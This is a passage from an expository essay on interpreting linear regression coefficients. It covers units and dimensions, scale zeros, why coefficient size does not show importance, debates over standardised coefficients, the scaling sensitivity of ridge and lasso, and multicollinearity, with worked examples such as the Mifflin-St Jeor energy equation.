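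But fitted coefficients can have a physical meaning. In *Let us invest in teaching our students about dimensions*, Furbish describes a student who fits a line to the metabolic rate of peccaries (pig-like animals) against their average foraging speed. The intercept is the metabolic rate at zero speed, which can be read as the rate at rest. The slope is a power divided by a speed, which has the dimension of a force, and Furbish interprets it as the friction the animal has to overcome. He connects this to an existing hypothesis about how much energy running takes. The dimension narrowed down what the slope could be, though it did not prove his interpretation.

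The same exercise gives mixed results for the Mifflin-St Jeor equation. The coefficient for body weight is about 0.48 watts per kilogram, and energy use per kilogram of tissue is a familiar idea in physiology. The coefficient for height has the dimension of force divided by time, which has no obvious physiological meaning.

A coefficient's unit also doesn't show which other features the model holds fixed. The two body-weight coefficients, 9.99 and 15.1, have the same unit, but only the first holds height, age and sex constant. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, makes this distinction for coefficients in general.

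### Where zero lies

Some conversions move the zero as well as changing the size of the unit. Lee and colleagues distinguish ratio scales, on which zero means none of the quantity, from interval scales, on which zero is a convention. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale, while the Celsius scale is an interval scale because its zero was set at the freezing point of water for convenience.

Suppose a model has a coefficient b for temperature in degrees Celsius. A temperature in kelvins is 273.15 higher, so the same model in kelvins has the term b × (kelvins − 273.15). The coefficient stays the same and the intercept falls by 273.15b. In Fahrenheit, the coefficient becomes b ÷ 1.8 and the intercept falls by 32b ÷ 1.8. Refitting the model by least squares after either conversion also gives the same predictions, provided that the model has an intercept.

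The separate products depend on the choice of scale. In the formula 5(blood pressure) + 3(body temperature) + 7(BMI), a temperature of 37 °C contributed 111 of the patient's 886 points, about an eighth. In kelvins, the same temperature is 310.15 and contributes 930.45 of 1,705.45 points, more than half. A hospital that switched to kelvins and raised its threshold by 819.45 would make the same diagnoses as before. A doctor therefore learns nothing about the patient from the fact that temperature "contributed 111 points", but one degree of fever adds 3 points on either scale.

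Body weight, height and age all have a true zero, but no patient is anywhere near it. The 5 kcal in the equation for men is the prediction for a man with no body weight, no height and no age, whereas a peccary standing still is an ordinary animal. One can rewrite the equation around a more useful starting point:

kcal per day = 1,717.5 + 10 × (body weight − 80) + 6.25 × (height − 178) − 5 × (age − 40)

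This gives the same predictions as the original, but the constant is now the estimate for the baseline man in the SHAP example, and the products are the shares SHAP would give. These shares are easier to defend than the claim that 1,093.75 of someone's kilocalories are due to height.

### Scores with no unit of their own

So far the reply has relied on an outcome whose unit is independent of the equation. Mifflin and colleagues measured resting energy use by indirect calorimetry, which calculates it from the gases a person breathes. If someone doubled every coefficient in the equation, the measurements would show that the new predictions were wrong.

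The tumour rule has no such outcome. Its sum is in points, so 0.3 must mean 0.3 points per square millimetre, but only the rule defines a point, so the size of a point can be changed. The visualisation algorithm of Huber and colleagues changes it by dividing a linear discriminant function's coefficients and threshold by the largest coefficient before drawing the function. For the tumour rule this gives coefficients of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and a threshold of 20. The tumour that scored 11 now scores 22, and every diagnosis stays the same. Attaching units to these coefficients satisfies the rule for addition, but a doctor still cannot know what the total measures. Rescaling does not affect the exchange rates, since 1 ÷ 0.6 is still 1.67 mm² for each percentage point of growth.

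The sum is easier to justify in logistic regression, where it is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a case belongs to the class divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds have no unit. As Furbish explains, functions such as logarithms and exponentials make physical sense only for dimensionless arguments, so each coefficient must have the inverse of its feature's unit. For example, if a coefficient is 0.05 per year, 20 years add 1 to the log-odds and multiply the odds by about 2.7.

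Log-odds have a meaning outside the model, although few doctors think in them. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, and log-odds of 2 to about 88 per cent. If the model is right, about 88 in every 100 patients with a sum of 2 have the disease, which can be checked against hospital records. Doubling all the coefficients and the intercept would change the prediction for these patients from 88 to 98 per cent, which could be refuted using the same records. By Kovalerchuk's definition, "log-odds" is still a term foreign to medicine, but software can easily convert log-odds to a probability, which is a familiar term in medicine.

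### Dawes and incomparable predictors

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding unlike things is exactly what linear models are good for. On his account, experts are good at choosing which features matter and at knowing whether more of each is better or worse, but they are worse than a formula at combining information from "diverse and incomparable sources".

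Dawes called a linear model improper if its coefficients do not come from an optimal fit to the outcome, such as when someone chooses them by intuition or makes them all equal. His main example concerns 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers later rated them on a five-point scale. The features were a score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the student's undergraduate college. After standardisation, an equally weighted sum of the three correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. A sum with coefficients fitted to half the students correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the ratings, but that figure is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year.

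Standardisation means expressing each feature in standard deviations from its average, and Dawes's case depends on it. He wrote in a footnote that giving GRE scores and grade averages equal coefficients without this step "would be nonsensical". He compares two applicants, one with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. The raw sums are 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades hardly matter. If the standard deviations were 100 and 0.3, the second applicant would be 0.7 standard deviations behind on the examination but 1.33 ahead on grades, and would have the higher total. How many GRE points count as much as one grade point then depends on how widely the applicants vary on each measure. This removes the units but does not show that one standard deviation of each should count the same.

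The result also supports sums less strongly than it first appears to. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain that equal coefficients can beat fitted ones when data are scarce, because the errors in estimating the coefficients can be larger than the real differences between them. This does not show that linear models generally predict better in new settings. Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage of formulas over experts to applying the same procedure to every case, which nonlinear models and the logical rules that Kovalerchuk's group prefers can also do.

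One of the studies Dawes cites is more awkward for Kovalerchuk. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a linear model using the recorded features did. Unlike "severity", the weighted sum does not belong to medical language. It still carried information about survival, although that doesn't make it an explanation.

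### The part of the objection that survives

A linear model does not compute 3 kg + 5 m, so Kovalerchuk and McCoy's objection fails as they stated it. It also fails as a general claim that the totals are meaningless, because totals in kilocalories per day or log-odds have a meaning outside the model. The objection does hold for a raw discriminant score, such as the tumour rule's, at least until someone measures how often tumours with each score are malignant.

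Every model with mixed units still has exchange rates that need justifying. When all the features are temperatures in degrees, counting each degree equally makes sense as a starting point, even if the data later show it to be wrong. Kilograms and centimetres have no such starting point. The rate of 1.6 cm per kilogram comes entirely from the 498 people whom Mifflin and colleagues measured and from the choice of features in their model. Checking the units cannot show whether the rate is right, so a nutritionist who wants to defend it has to use evidence from physiology or new measurements.

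## Why the size of a coefficient does not show importance

The largest coefficient in a linear model does not show which feature matters most when the features have different units, because changing a feature's unit changes the size of its coefficient. The last of the five arguments for interpretability on Huber and colleagues' list was that readers can find the most important feature by looking for the largest coefficient.

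### How a change of units reverses a ranking

Kovalerchuk and colleagues demonstrate this with a graph on which a straight line separates two classes of objects, with length on the horizontal axis and weight in kilograms on the vertical axis. If the line were vertical, length alone would decide the class, and if it were horizontal, weight alone would. For any line in between, the slope depends on the units. The same line is flatter than 45° with length in decimetres and steeper with length in metres. If we called length more important when the line is steeper than 45° and weight more important when it is flatter, changing the unit of length would change the answer.

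Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the line is

0.5 × length (dm) + 1 × weight (kg) = 20

The ratio of the coefficients gives the slope of the line, which corresponds to an angle of about 27°. If length is measured in metres instead, the first coefficient becomes 5 and the angle becomes about 79°. An object 1.2 m long that weighs 14 kg lies exactly on the line in both versions, and every other object stays on the same side of it.

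Huber and colleagues also change the units in their tumour rule. Its coefficient for size is 0.3 per square millimetre, less than the 0.5 for growth. Per square centimetre it is 30, sixty times the coefficient for growth, although a tumour of 10 mm² still scores 3 points for its size. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) cites a real regression that predicts the logarithm of men's earnings from their height, with a slope of 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile.

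Kovalerchuk's group concludes that coefficients can express importance only if the features are homogeneous. A common unit prevents this kind of reversal, because converting every feature at once multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, but it isn't enough to make the coefficients show importance. In *Regression Coefficients & Units of Measurement*, Giles (2015) imagines two features in dollars with coefficients of 2 and 4. The first has a standard deviation of about two dollars and the second of about two cents. A typical difference therefore changes the prediction by about four dollars for the first feature but only about eight cents for the second, which has the larger coefficient.

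### Four rankings of height and body weight

In the Mifflin-St Jeor equation, either height or weight can appear more important, depending on how one compares them. The last row of the table assumes illustrative standard deviations of 7 cm for height and 15 kg for weight.

| Comparison | Height | Body weight | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, height in cm | 6.25 | 10 | How much does one more centimetre or kilogram add? |
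| Coefficient, height in m | 625 | 10 | How much does one more metre or kilogram add? |
| Contribution for a man of 175 cm and 70 kg | 1,094 | 700 | How does his total divide up, counting from zero? |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | 44 | 150 | How much do typical differences between men change the estimate? |

All four rows are correct. The second row is useless in practice because men almost never differ in height by a metre. The first is useful to someone who has a reason to compare a centimetre with a kilogram.

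The calculation in the third row can be adapted to a whole population by multiplying each coefficient by the average of its feature. Grömping, a statistician, calls this "level importance" and traces it to the political scientist Christopher Achen. Both kinds of contribution depend on where zero lies. When contributions are measured from the baseline man in the SHAP example, the same man's body weight contributes most, with −100 kcal against −18.75 for his height.

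The fourth row describes a population, so it would be the right one for a researcher who wants to know why the equation gives different men different estimates. For a man who wants to change his own energy use, height has no importance because he can't change it, but losing 10 kg would lower his estimate by 100 kcal.

King (1986) makes a similar point in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, using an invented example that predicts a person's yearly visits to the doctor from the number of apples and oranges they eat each week. Each extra apple lowers the prediction by 1.5 visits and each extra orange by 0.25, so someone who can have only one piece of fruit should take the apple. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange costs five cents, a dollar buys two apples, which lower the prediction by three visits, or 20 oranges, which lower it by five.

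King then adds a third feature, the person's opinion of how beneficial doctors are, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a coefficient of 2. This is larger than the 1.5 for apples, but opinion can't be measured by price or in pieces of fruit. King concludes that no meaningful comparison is possible without a common unit. That seems slightly too strong. The model does imply that three points of opinion offset four apples, and a researcher could test that. But nothing in the model justifies comparing one point with one apple.

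### Putting features on a common scale

The usual remedy is standardisation, as in Dawes's study. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, s, turns a least-squares coefficient b into b × s, so the feature's unit cancels. With height in centimetres the result is 6.25 × 7 = 43.75, and in metres it is 625 × 0.07 = 43.75. Many authors also divide the outcome by its standard deviation, but this divides every coefficient by the same number and does not change their ranking.

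The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows how much standardising the inputs can change the ranking of coefficients. It uses 1985 wage data on 534 American workers. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, at 0.117 in absolute size, against 0.055 for a year of education, 0.035 for a year of experience and −0.031 for a year of age. After standardisation, experience, age and education have the largest coefficients. Education drops from first to last among these three, although all three are measured in years, because workers differ much less in education than in experience or age.

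The tutorial also wrongly gives the education coefficient as 0.055 dollars an hour for each year of education, when the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage. An extra year of education therefore raises the predicted wage by about 13 per cent, since 10 to the power of 0.055 is about 1.13.

Range scaling divides each feature by the difference between its largest and smallest values, so the new coefficient is the change in the prediction across that range. If the men in a sample are between 160 and 195 cm tall, the coefficient for height becomes 6.25 × 35, or about 219 kcal. Adding one man who is 208 cm tall would raise it to 300 kcal. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, warn about this sensitivity to outliers and add that the extremes often depend on the size of the sample. Snyder and colleagues scaled their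 attributes this way before ordering them by their coefficients, so a change of units would not affect the ordering, but one unusual patient could.

A researcher can also choose the range from knowledge of the subject rather than from the sample. Grace and Bollen (2005) recommend such a "relevant range" in *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*. They illustrate it with data from 90 shrubland sites in Southern California that burned in 1993, after altering some correlations to make a better example. One more unit of fire severity lowers plant cover by 7.32 percentage points, while one more metre of elevation raises it by 0.05, counting indirect effects. In standard deviations, the two effects are almost equal in size, at −0.386 and 0.414. For the relevant ranges, Grace and Bollen use the full spread of severity and elevation at the sites and, for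 cover, zero to the highest value in five years of fieldwork. Across these ranges, severity lowers cover by 19 per cent of its range and elevation raises it by 21.9 per cent, a difference in size too small to be reliable.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues need a similar scale when they replace a linear boundary with a staircase of rules. For a step 10 m long and 50 kg high, they ask an expert for the smallest difference that matters in each measurement, and use those differences as units. If the expert answers 2 m and 5 kg, the step is 5 units long and 10 units high, and they call the rule more sensitive to length. If the expert answers 2 m and 25 kg, the step is still 5 units long but only 2 units high, and they call the rule more sensitive to weight. The rules keep the original measurements, which helps the expert judge them, but ranking the features still requires a scale from outside the model.

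Analysts also rank features by their t-statistics. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample. The coefficient and its standard error have the same unit, so the ratio has none. It measures the strength of the evidence that a coefficient differs from zero, which depends on the amount of data. Quadrupling the number of people in a study roughly doubles every t-statistic without changing how much a centimetre adds to the prediction. Huber and colleagues object that t-statistics rely on assumptions that are hard to justify and often unstated. The usual standard errors do assume, for example, that the model's errors are independent and equally spread.

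Within one model, however, t-statistics are closely related to standardised coefficients. The standard deviation of 7 cm is for men of all weights, but the coefficient of 6.25 compares men of the same weight and age. Hess's *Which variables have the biggest effect?* follows a 1994 article by Johan Bring in arguing that the standard deviation should also be for these men. If it were only 5 cm, height's standardised coefficient would be 31 kcal instead of 44.

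The correction multiplies s by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. The same quantity appears in the standard error, which for n people and a typical model error of σ is approximately σ ÷ (s√(1 − R²) × √n). Dividing b by this gives

t ≈ b × s√(1 − R²) × √n ÷ σ

Since √n ÷ σ is the same for every feature in the model, ranking features by the size of t gives the same order as ranking them by the corrected standardised coefficient. Hess proves that the agreement is exact with the precise formulas.

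### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Standardisation removes the choice of unit but makes the coefficient depend on which observations are in the sample. King shows this with an example that starts with three observations, in which x is 2, 4 and 4 and y is 5, 5 and 6. Least squares gives y = 4.5 + 0.25x. With both variables standardised, the coefficient is 0.50. He then adds a fourth observation, x = 20 and y = 9.5, which lies exactly on the line. The slope is still 0.25, but the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98 because x now varies much more.

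The ranking in the running example can change for the same reason. Suppose a rowing club accepts only men within a narrow range of body weights, so that the standard deviation is 4 kg for weight but still 7 cm for height. One standard deviation then corresponds to 40 kcal for weight and 44 kcal for height. Height is now the more "important" feature, although the equation is the same and nothing about metabolism has changed. *Evils of Standardization*, a set of course notes on structural coefficients, makes the same comparison between two populations that differ only in the variance of one feature. All their standardised coefficients differ, so a reader who saw only those would think the populations had nothing in common.

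In epidemiology, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) made this criticism in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations as measures of effect*. A doctor who wants to know what a treatment does needs an answer that doesn't depend on how much the doses happened to vary in one study.

Critics also complain that standardisation discards the physical units. King mocks eating "one additional standard deviation of apples". Salih and Wang (2024) argue in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that after scaling, users can no longer tell how a change in a feature affects the outcome. This objection is weaker, because dividing the standardised coefficient of 43.75 by the standard deviation of 7 cm recovers the original 6.25 kcal per centimetre. The information is lost only if the analyst doesn't publish the standard deviations, and Grace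 and Bollen advise researchers always to report the original coefficients as well.

King's more basic objection is that standardising adds no information, so features that nobody could compare beforehand still can't be compared afterwards. Grace and Bollen question whether one standard deviation counts the same for every feature, an assumption that Dawes's sums also needed.

Standardised coefficients have long had defenders as well as critics. The geneticist Sewall Wright used them in 1921 when he developed path analysis, a method for tracing effects through a chain of variables, and in 1960 he argued that they offered a second and sometimes deeper way to understand the same data. According to Grace and Bollen, Lowell Hargens added in 1976 that they are appropriate when the theory itself is about relative variation. King partly agrees, because points on an attitude scale have no natural size,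 so a person's position relative to other people may be the more meaningful measure. After Robert Luskin defended some limited uses of standardised coefficients, King (1991) called the qualifications appropriate in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*.

Gelman defends standardising on practical grounds. He concedes that it does not settle questions of cause or allow comparisons between data sets, but he considers standard deviations a better default than the usual alternative, which is whatever unit the data file happens to use. In his model of Americans' party loyalties in 1992, the raw coefficient is −0.98 for being black and 0.49 for the parents' party. The first is the difference between two groups of people, while the second is for a single step on a scale of parental loyalties. After rescaling, the coefficient for the parents' party is 1.66,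 clearly the larger of the two.

Gelman divides numerical features by two standard deviations instead of one, so that their coefficients are comparable with those of yes-or-no features. A feature that is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the step from 0 to 1 is two standard deviations. The choice changes which feature has the largest coefficient in the unrounded Mifflin-St Jeor model, where being male adds 166 kcal. With the illustrative spread of 15 kg, body weight comes second to sex when its coefficient is for one standard deviation (about 150 kcal) and first when it is for two (about 300 kcal).

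Whether a standardised coefficient is useful depends on the question. It describes a model together with a population, because it depends on how much the input varies in that population. This makes it suitable for explaining why predictions differ within that population, but a poor guide to what would happen to one patient or to people whose inputs vary differently. Gelman himself recommends it as a supplement to the original coefficients.

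### When the choice of units changes the predictions

All these rankings leave the model's predictions alone, since least squares gives the same predictions in any units. Two popular variants, ridge regression and the lasso, do not. Both penalise large coefficients, which can make a model more stable when features are correlated. They choose the coefficients that minimise

ridge: ½ × (sum of squared errors) + ½λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

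lasso: ½ × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The intercept is normally exempt.

For a single feature, the solutions are simple enough to work out by hand. Let x and y be the feature and the outcome after subtracting their averages, and suppose that they rise together. Then

least squares: b = Σxy ÷ Σx²

ridge: b = Σxy ÷ (Σx² + λ)

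lasso: b = (Σxy − λ) ÷ Σx², or 0 if λ is larger than Σxy

Take three men of 70 kg, all aged 30, who are 165, 175 and 185 cm tall and whose energy use matches the Mifflin-St Jeor equation exactly. The tallest uses 62.5 kcal a day more than the average of 1,648.75, and the shortest uses 62.5 less. In centimetres, Σx² is 200 and Σxy is 1,250. In metres, they are 0.02 and 12.5. The predictions for the tallest man, in kcal per day, are:

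| Method | Height in cm | Height in m |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1,711 | 1,711 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.02 | 1,711 | 1,680 |
| Lasso, λ = 20 | 1,710 | 1,649 |

When height is measured in metres, ridge regression shrinks its coefficient from 625 to 312.5, and the lasso sets it to zero, which removes height from the model. When height is measured in centimetres, the same penalties barely change the coefficient, because it is a hundred times smaller.

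With one feature, converting λ along with the feature solves the problem. In ridge regression, λ has the unit of the feature squared, and 0.02 square metres is 10,000 times as much as 0.02 square centimetres. This doesn't work with two features measured in different kinds of units. The ridge penalty for height and body weight adds the square of a coefficient in kcal per day per centimetre to the square of a coefficient in kcal per day per kilogram, and no single unit for λ can make those terms compatible. Kovalerchuk and McCoy's objection to adding 3 kg to 5 m therefore applies to this penalty, although it doesn't apply to a linear model's prediction.

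Standardising the features before fitting solves the problem of units, because every coefficient then has the unit of the outcome. But the choice of scaling becomes part of the model. Huber and colleagues warn that penalties bring in assumptions that are hard to justify, and the choice of scaling is a good example. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four real data sets, once after standardising the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. They chose λ separately for each fit by cross-validation, which tests different values on data held back from the fitting. On a data set about triazines, a family of chemical compounds, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of zero with the other scaling.

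Scaling affects coefficients even when features have no units. Suppose a yes-or-no feature truly adds 166 kcal, and an analyst codes it as 0 or 1 and fits a ridge model to 100 people with λ = 10. If there is no noise and the feature is uncorrelated with the others, Larsson and Wallin's formula gives a coefficient of about 119 when half the people have the characteristic and 79 when a tenth do. Dividing the feature by its standard deviation before fitting, then converting the coefficient back to the original scale, gives 151 in both cases. The lasso needs division by the variance instead to treat rare and common characteristics alike. Larsson and Wallin prove that no scaling of this kind works for the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, and they adjust the penalty on each feature instead.

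## How correlated inputs make coefficients unstable

Reading a coefficient as the effect of a feature "all else equal" assumes that the other features can stay fixed, but features often change together. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, so the coefficient of body weight means something different when height is also in the model. When one feature rarely changes without another, the data contain little information about their separate effects, and their coefficients can be large, unstable and opposite in sign. Statisticians call this multicollinearity, and standardising the features does not fix it.

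### What "all else equal" compares

The Mifflin-St Jeor data gave two coefficients for body weight, 15.1 kcal per kilogram alone and 9.99 with height, age and sex in the model, and both are correct. The first compares heavier people with lighter people, who differ in other ways too. The second compares people of different weights who share the same height, age and sex. Least squares connects the two exactly, apart from rounding:

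15.1 = 9.99 + 6.25 × h − 4.92 × a + 166 × s

Here h, a and s are the average amounts by which height, age and the proportion of men rose with each extra kilogram in the sample. The coefficient 15.1 is the right one for a prediction based only on a stranger's weight. An estimate of what ten extra kilograms would do to one adult should start from 9.99, because gaining weight doesn't change an adult's height or sex.

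Sometimes the comparison that a coefficient describes is almost impossible to make. In the wage data from the scikit-learn tutorial, wages rise with age when age is considered alone, but the coefficient of age is negative. That coefficient compares workers of different ages who have the same education and experience, and the data contain hardly any such workers. In the five rows that the tutorial prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, and the averages for all 534 workers fit the same formula to within a hundredth of a year. Experience therefore seems to have been calculated as the years since a person left school and, if so, workers with the same education and experience must also be the same age.

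The 13 per cent rise in the predicted wage for an extra year of education also assumes that age and experience both stay the same. But a worker of the same age with one more year of education has one year less experience, so the logarithm of the predicted wage rises by 0.0547 − 0.0350 = 0.0197, a wage increase of about 5 per cent.

### Two features that nearly coincide

Suppose a researcher predicts resting energy use from height and arm span. In this invented example, the correlation between height and arm span is 0.95. The correlation with energy use is 0.6 for height and 0.5 for arm span.

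If we standardise the features and the outcome, the least-squares formula b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy becomes simpler. Dividing XᵀX by the number of people gives C, the table of correlations between the features. Dividing Xᵀy by the same number gives R, the list of each feature's correlation with the outcome. Sharma and colleagues start their analysis from the result, in which w is the list of standardised coefficients:

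w = C⁻¹R

For two features whose correlation with each other is r, this means

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) ÷ (1 − r²)

If height and arm span were uncorrelated (r = 0), each standardized coefficient would equal the feature's correlation with energy use, which is 0.6 for height and 0.5 for arm span. With r = 0.95, the coefficient for height is (0.6 − 0.475) ÷ 0.0975, or about 1.28, and the coefficient for arm span is (0.5 − 0.57) ÷ 0.0975, or about −0.72. Arm span gets a large negative coefficient even though people with longer arms tend to use more energy.

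The same model looks less strange when we write it in terms of the sum and the difference of the standardised features:

prediction = 0.28 × (height + arm span) + 1.00 × (height − arm span)

The sum and the difference correspond to the eigenvectors of C, which are feature combinations that are uncorrelated with each other. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how much that combination varies in the data. The eigenvalue is 1 + r = 1.95 for the sum and 1 − r = 0.05 for the difference. For the sum, least squares divides the average of the two outcome correlations, 0.55, by the eigenvalue 1.95 to get 0.28. For the difference, it divides half the gap between the correlations, 0.05, by the eigenvalue 0.05 to get 1.00. The small gap therefore contributes more to each coefficient than the average correlation does. If arm span's correlation with energy use were 0.6 instead of 0.5, both coefficients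 would be 0.31.

The negative coefficient may be correct. Height and arm span together explain 41 per cent of the variance in energy use, against 36 per cent for height alone, so the difference between the two measurements carries some information. (A feature that helps only by cancelling noise in another is called a suppressor variable.) But the coefficient of 1.28 is the predicted difference in energy use between two people with the same arm span whose heights differ by one standard deviation. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, fewer than one in a thousand people of average arm span are at least one standard deviation taller than average.

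### Variance inflation

So far the example has treated the correlations as known. In practice a researcher estimates them from a sample, and dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies the errors. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, measures by how much:

VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

As before, R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features can predict. Sharma and colleagues show that the variance of a standardised coefficient, for a given set of inputs, is

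(variance of the outcome that the inputs leave unexplained ÷ number of cases) × VIF

They add that this is a lower bound, because the inputs also differ from one sample to the next.

For height and arm span, the VIF is 1 ÷ 0.0975, or about 10.3. Analysts often treat a VIF above 10 as a sign of severe collinearity. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 3.2 times as large as it would be for uncorrelated features. If height and body weight had a correlation of 0.45, the VIF would be about 1.25 and the standard errors only 12 per cent larger. Changing a feature's unit doesn't affect its VIF, because the other features predict height in inches exactly as well as height in centimetres.

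Collecting more data reduces the variance, but it doesn't make the coefficients of similar features similar. With unlimited data, the coefficients in the example would settle at 1.28 and −0.72.

The problem doesn't show up in the model's accuracy either. Replacing these coefficients with 0.78 and −0.22 would lower the variance explained only from 41 to 38.5 per cent, because it changes only the weight on the difference between the features, which hardly varies. Adding 0.5 to both coefficients would change the weight on the sum of the features, and the predictions would be worse than guessing the average for everybody. In physics, a soft mode is a direction in which a system can move with little energy, and Sharma and colleagues apply the term to combinations with small eigenvalues.

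The scikit-learn tutorial refits its wage model 25 times, each time leaving out a fifth of the workers. In some fits experience has a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in others the signs are reversed.

Equations for resting energy use also have very different coefficients for height. *Analysis of Predictive Equations for Estimating Resting Energy Expenditure* lists a set from the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the United Nations University that uses body weight and height, with separate coefficients for each age group. For men, an extra 10 cm lowers the estimate by 2.7 kcal between the ages of 18 and 30, raises it by 1.6 kcal between 30 and 60, and raises it by 113 kcal after that. In the Mifflin-St Jeor equation, the same 10 cm adds 62.5 kcal at every age. Yet for a man of 70 kg and 175 cm, the two sets of predictions differ by only 3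 to 9 per cent at the ages of 25, 45 and 65. The correlation between height and body weight may partly explain why the coefficients vary so much, although the age groups may also differ in other ways. A reader who saw only the formula for young men would conclude that height slightly lowers energy use.

### Superconductors and glass

Sharma and colleagues tested their analysis on two data sets from physics. The first covers 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The outcome to predict is that temperature, and the 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The second data set comes from simulations of a glass-forming liquid and covers 40,000 particles. The outcome is how far each particle tends to move, and the 60 features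 are six properties of the particle's surroundings, each averaged over ten distances.

They fitted ordinary least squares to 500 random resamples of each data set. With ten cases per feature (810 materials or 600 particles), the coefficients often varied between fits by at least their average size. With 200 cases per feature, the coefficients varied much less, and the models explained about 74 per cent of the variance in cases not used for fitting, almost the same as in the cases used for fitting. The models showed no sign of overfitting, but similar features still had coefficients of opposite sign.

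The weighted mean of the elements' atomic radii had one of the largest coefficients in the superconductor model. It also had a VIF of around 10,000, which makes its standard error about 100 times what it would be without correlation. The smallest eigenvalue in these data was about 0.00005, so least squares multiplied the component in that direction by 20,000. When features have a natural order and each resembles its neighbours, as in the glass data, the combinations with small eigenvalues tend to have weights that alternate in sign along the list. This explains why the glass coefficients also alternated in sign.

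One of their examples of physically inconsistent coefficients may have a physical explanation. The mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses have correlations of the same sign with the critical temperature, but coefficients of opposite sign. The gap between the two means measures how unequal the masses are, which could matter physically. For example, both means are 10 for two elements with masses of 10 and 10, but for masses of 4 and 16 the mean is 10 and the geometric mean is 8. A reader who looks at one coefficient at a time would miss this. The data set also contains several other measures of the same inequality.

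The problem remained in these results even though all the features were standardised, which put every coefficient in the same unit. In the glass data, the most closely correlated features were measurements of the same property at neighbouring distances, which is what Kovalerchuk's group means by homogeneous features. Multicollinearity is therefore a strong objection to reading coefficients one by one, but not to mixing units. Multicollinearity may even be worse when features share a unit, since neighbouring pixels in an image are usually more alike than a patient's temperature and cholesterol.

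### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is a common remedy. In the version that Sharma and colleagues use, the strength of the penalty is α, which equals the λ of the earlier ridge formula divided by the number of cases. The solution is

w = (C + αI)⁻¹R

where I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This adds α to every eigenvalue before the division. With α = 0.1, the coefficient of the sum of height and arm span barely changes, from 0.55 ÷ 1.95 = 0.28 to 0.55 ÷ 2.05 = 0.27. The coefficient of the difference falls from 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1 to 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33. That gives 0.60 for height and −0.07 for arm span.

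| α | Height | Arm span | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | −0.72 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 28% |

Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on the noise that remains under ridge regression. A combination with eigenvalue μ contributes to the VIF in proportion to μ ÷ (μ + α)². This expression is largest when μ = α, where it equals 1 ÷ (4α), so no feature's VIF can exceed 1 ÷ (4α). An α of 0.025 therefore keeps every VIF at or below 10. In their two physics data sets and five others, including data on wine quality and online news, the largest VIF stayed close to this limit over a wide range of α.

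Stable coefficients can still be hard to interpret. As α grows, ridge coefficients become proportional to R, the list of each feature's separate correlation with the outcome. They gradually stop measuring how a feature is related to the outcome with all else equal, and instead measure how it is related to the outcome on its own. In the table, the coefficient for arm span is negative at α = 0.1 and positive at α = 0.2. Predictive accuracy often doesn't settle which α to use, because many values predict about equally well on real data. In *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, an earlier study by the same group, the relative sizes of the coefficients changed chaotically as α varied over several orders of magnitude, while accuracy hardly changed. The coefficients began to settle only at around α = 0.1, where accuracy was starting to fall. Sharma and colleagues conclude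 that no single α is right for interpretation.

### Dropping features

If two features carry nearly the same information, an analyst can drop one. When the scikit-learn tutorial removes age from the wage model, the coefficient of experience becomes much more stable. But the coefficient now includes whatever age contributed, so it no longer describes how wages vary with experience among people of the same age.

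The lasso drops features automatically, but which one it drops can depend on small differences in the data. In the height and arm span example, a lasso penalty of 0.1 (on the same scale as α) gives coefficients of 0.5 for height and zero for arm span. Height's correlation with energy use is 0.6 and arm span's is 0.5. If these correlations were swapped, the coefficients would be swapped too. The tutorial also warns that the lasso's choice between age and experience is unstable.

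The lasso also doesn't reliably remove near-duplicate features. In the earlier glass study, several of the smallest lasso models kept two features that had a correlation of 0.99 with each other. Predictions from ten features had a correlation of 0.74 with the true values, compared with 0.88 for predictions from all 276.

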